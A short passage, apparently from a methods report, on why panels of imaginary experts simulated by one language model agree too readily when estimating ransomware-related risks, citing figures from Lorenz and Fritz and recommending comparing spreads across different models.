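| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Giving each copy a different personality does little to make the errors less alike. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different imaginary experts on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same expert on different models differed by 4.8. After the experts saw a summary of one another's arguments, the first difference shrank to 0.5 points and the second only to 4.4. A panel run on one model would therefore seem to agree almost perfectly, even though another model would have given a different answer.

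The agreement is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread before any discussion and at the differences between language models. Different language models should also make more independent errors than copies of one model, but they may have been trained on much of the same text. If that text exaggerates a risk, they could all exaggerate it.
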